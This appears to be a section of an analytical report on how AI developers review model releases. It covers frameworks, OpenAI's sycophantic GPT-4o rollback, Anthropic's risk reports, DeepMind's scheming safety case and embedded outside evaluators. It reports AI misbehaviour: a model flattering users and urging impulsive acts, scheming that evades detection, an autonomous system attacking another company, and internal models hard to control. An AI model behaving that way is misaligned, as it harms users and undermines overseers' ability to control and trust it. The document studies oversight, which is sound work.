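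Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If all of them did, the risk limit could rise with every release in the industry without anyone revising a document. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

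It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a position resembling an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure only what companies wrote. A company could ignore an excellent framework, or refuse to release dangerous models despite having a vague one. The scoring also involves judgment. SaferAI, the organization behind it, used a benchmark by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos also co-wrote the study, so the companies may not agree that the benchmark is the right standard. Stelling and colleagues themselves say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

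Under a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The fine gives the developer a reason to follow its framework, but also a reason to word it so that it is hard to violate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one release decision in unusual detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI acknowledged could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

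In OpenAI's review process, automated evaluations measured skills such as math and coding, along with some aspects of personality. Experienced staff also talked with the model to see how it behaved, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people respond to each.

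The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the update.

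By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This launch combined two of the failures described earlier. The evaluations that could block it tested for other dangers, and the company overrode the people who had noticed something. The A/B test was also a particularly poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not the model is good for its users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

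Unlike the top managers before the Challenger launch, the people who approved this update apparently knew about the objection. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone gave the testers a reasoned written answer, so the case can't be counted in a dissent-bypass rate. It also doesn't say how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and the weight their doubts deserved depends on that.

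OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

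These changes address the actual causes, but a promise to block launches doesn't show that OpenAI has blocked one. The most convincing evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back because testers objected, even though users liked it in the A/B test. OpenAI could also use the withdrawn version as a planted error, putting it through the new process under another name, with reviewers who had never used it, to see whether they stopped it.

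OpenAI limited the damage from an update by reversing it in about a day. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't take back the release because anyone can keep a copy.

### Releases held back and releases hurried

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computer systems. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to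 its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic found a problem, limited access, and opened a similar model to the public only with safeguards in place, which is good evidence that a danger changed a release. It is weaker evidence that the formal review affected the decision, because an executive could have made the same decision without one. Restricting a model also advertises how powerful it is, so it may hurt a company less than it appears to.

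The companies' own statements are further evidence of restraint. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, to allow more security work on a recent model. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. As reported, neither statement includes the length of a delay, which would be the easiest detail for outsiders to check.

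There is also evidence of rushed testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. That could well be true, but automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update launched that month missed a fault that people had begun to sense by talking with the model.

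Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Even if the tests were done on time, outside experts could not check the report for mistakes before the public had the model.

In May 2025, about a week before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security standard had to guard against. Opus 4 was the first model it released under that standard. The change was public, and there is a reasonable case for it, since few organizations can stop a determined employee with legitimate access. The timing is still a warning sign, as it was when JPMorgan replaced its risk model. Anyone who changes a requirement shortly before it applies should have to show that they would have made the change anyway.

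The record is mixed even within one company. Anthropic restricted one model at some commercial cost but relaxed a requirement shortly before releasing another. It makes more sense to judge each release separately, since a verdict on the whole company would hide this difference.

### When a result is close to a threshold

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptably low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. One subject of the reports is whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research enough to be dangerous, since a company whose models rapidly build better models could lose control of the process.

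In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

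The public wording was defensible, but it left out that the company found the opposite plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

When a test can't establish whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, the company's response depends on who has the burden of proof. If staff must show that the model is below the threshold, a plausible crossing is enough to trigger the next safeguard, but if someone else must show that it is above, the same evidence isn't enough. A framework should therefore specify in advance how to handle inconclusive results. These are likely to come up often, because tests become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's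 August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

The same article reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. Like Jeon's broken gate, the safeguard had partly failed without an obvious sign. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but its length suggests that nobody was regularly testing that part of the safeguard with planted errors.

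Outside reviews have led Anthropic to revise its reports. In March 2026, METR published its review of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In May, it published its review of the automated-research section of the February Risk Report. Both times, METR also reviewed planned changes and expected Anthropic to update the public version. Such revisions can correct the reasoning behind future decisions, but they don't show whether a review has ever delayed a model's release.

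Timing also limits what such reviews can do. METR published its review of the August report on November 5, but the review covered models as of a date almost four months earlier. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, may also request an external review of the report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so.

### A safety case with no clear decision

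Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same kind of document that failed to protect the Nimrod. It covers scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argues that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it were both very good at avoiding detection and aware of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

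*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent a total of about four months of working time on the safety case but couldn't determine whether Google had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as exploratory research. If it was only research, removing it would not have changed any release. It could still be valuable as research, but it should not count as a safety check.

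The case also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A reader could therefore accept every test result and still not know what use of the model the case was meant to justify.

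The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. They point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost at least an estimated $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. Nobody had hidden the update, which went through a trusted channel that ordinary controls failed to protect. An AI with access to such a channel might not need stealth either. Their other main example, a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012, cost just over $460 million, which is below their own financial threshold for severe harm.

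The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and for making its argument unusually explicit. They could find these gaps only because the company had published so much. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement, so some answers may exist in documents the reviewers never saw. SaferAI took part in both this review and the scoring of frameworks, so the two criticisms are not entirely independent.

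### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use their models internally long before releasing them. In the summer of 2026, an autonomous system at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo says the incident arose much earlier in development than the final version, so even a good review just before release could not have prevented it.

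In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first team comes from METR. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
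|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within agreed limits | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected evaluations |
| Publication | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the conclusions | Public reports, with an account of the conditions and limits | Results on released models only, and OpenAI can request redactions |

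The details about METR's team come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

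According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first large assessment placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

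Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and could describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know that they can't fully check those conclusions. That is better than an undisclosed redaction, but they have to trust METR's judgment much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

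OpenAI's program has drawn more criticism. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

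If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from, such as employees who think managers ignored a warning and may not want those managers to know about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

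Publication rules can also delay findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the company releases the model during that period, the public learns of the problem too late to influence the release. A published report should therefore include the date the company first received each finding.

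Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful safeguard. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also raise disputes about access with the committee. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The published terms don't mention any power to stop or delay a release, so whether the findings affect a release depends on the committee and the company's executives.

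Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programs "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators could test for this by following each serious finding to a decision and recording whether anything changed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every three months and clear rules for escalating concerns. A six-week pilot may not coincide with any release decision.

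### Doubts among employees

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

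The article can be read as evidence that release review still works or that it has become ceremonial. The companies had not released these models, and Mills's sources said the companies were struggling to make them safe enough, as one would expect if the review could stop a release. But the sources also feared that executives would eventually overrule safety concerns, which suggests that they don't trust the review to keep working. Accounts from two dozen anonymous people also don't establish what share of the staff agrees, and worried staff are probably more likely to talk to a reporter.

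Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would prevent misuse by the public, but a check that applies only at release would miss any danger from internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

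Internal models are also harder for outsiders to learn about. Transluce can examine at least one of OpenAI's but can't publish results about it. If the most capable models stay inside the companies, a rule like this will cover the models the public has most reason to ask about. A company could at least publish how many internal models it has reviewed and how many it has restricted, without naming them.

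### Why outsiders can't calculate an override rate

Outsiders usually don't know how many flags a review raised or how many of them the company overrode. They see the models a company releases, but not those it dropped, retrained or delayed. They learn of an override only when the company admits it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or when someone leaks it.

Suppose two invented developers each release ten models in a year.

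| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate models reviewed | 20 | 10 |
| Candidates flagged | 12 | 2 |
| Flagged candidates dropped | 10 | 0 |
| Flagged candidates released anyway | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 17% | 100% |
| Models released | 10 | 10 |

Developer A's review stopped ten models and developer B's stopped none, but the public sees ten releases from each. If the overrides leaked, both developers would look equally bad, because each had two.

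Retesting can let an unsafe model pass by chance. A developer whose model fails a test can adjust the model and try again, and the public report may describe only the version that passed. This is fine if the adjustment fixed the fault. But if the adjustments changed nothing important and the test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, assuming the results are independent. A reader who knew that four earlier versions had failed would trust the pass much less.

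A developer could make the calculation possible by publishing a few facts about each review:

| Disclosure | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates reviewed, including those never released | Whether the review ever stops anything |
| Number of flags, by severity, and what happened to each | The override rate, and whether serious flags get more attention |
| Each threshold in force when testing began, with later changes | Whether the company moved a limit to fit a result |
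| Dates of the final version, the end of testing, the decision and the release | Whether the findings could have affected the decision |
| Number of objections, changes and written answers | How the company treats dissent |
| Position of the person who approved each override | Whether someone other than the product's owner could refuse |

Most of this would reveal little to a competitor. The surveillance court publishes how many applications it modifies without revealing whom the government wants to watch, and a developer could publish how many flags it raises without describing a weapon or a training method. Companies would need a common definition of a flag, because a company that logged every minor bug would have a very different rate from one that logged only dangerous capabilities.

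A company could lower its override rate by raising trivial flags and fixing them all, so an embedded evaluator could check the published counts against internal records. The rate would also be too imprecise to rank companies, because each has only a handful of major releases a year. The most useful number for a reader might be how many serious flags the company overrode, provided the evaluator had read each case and could publish the company's reasons.
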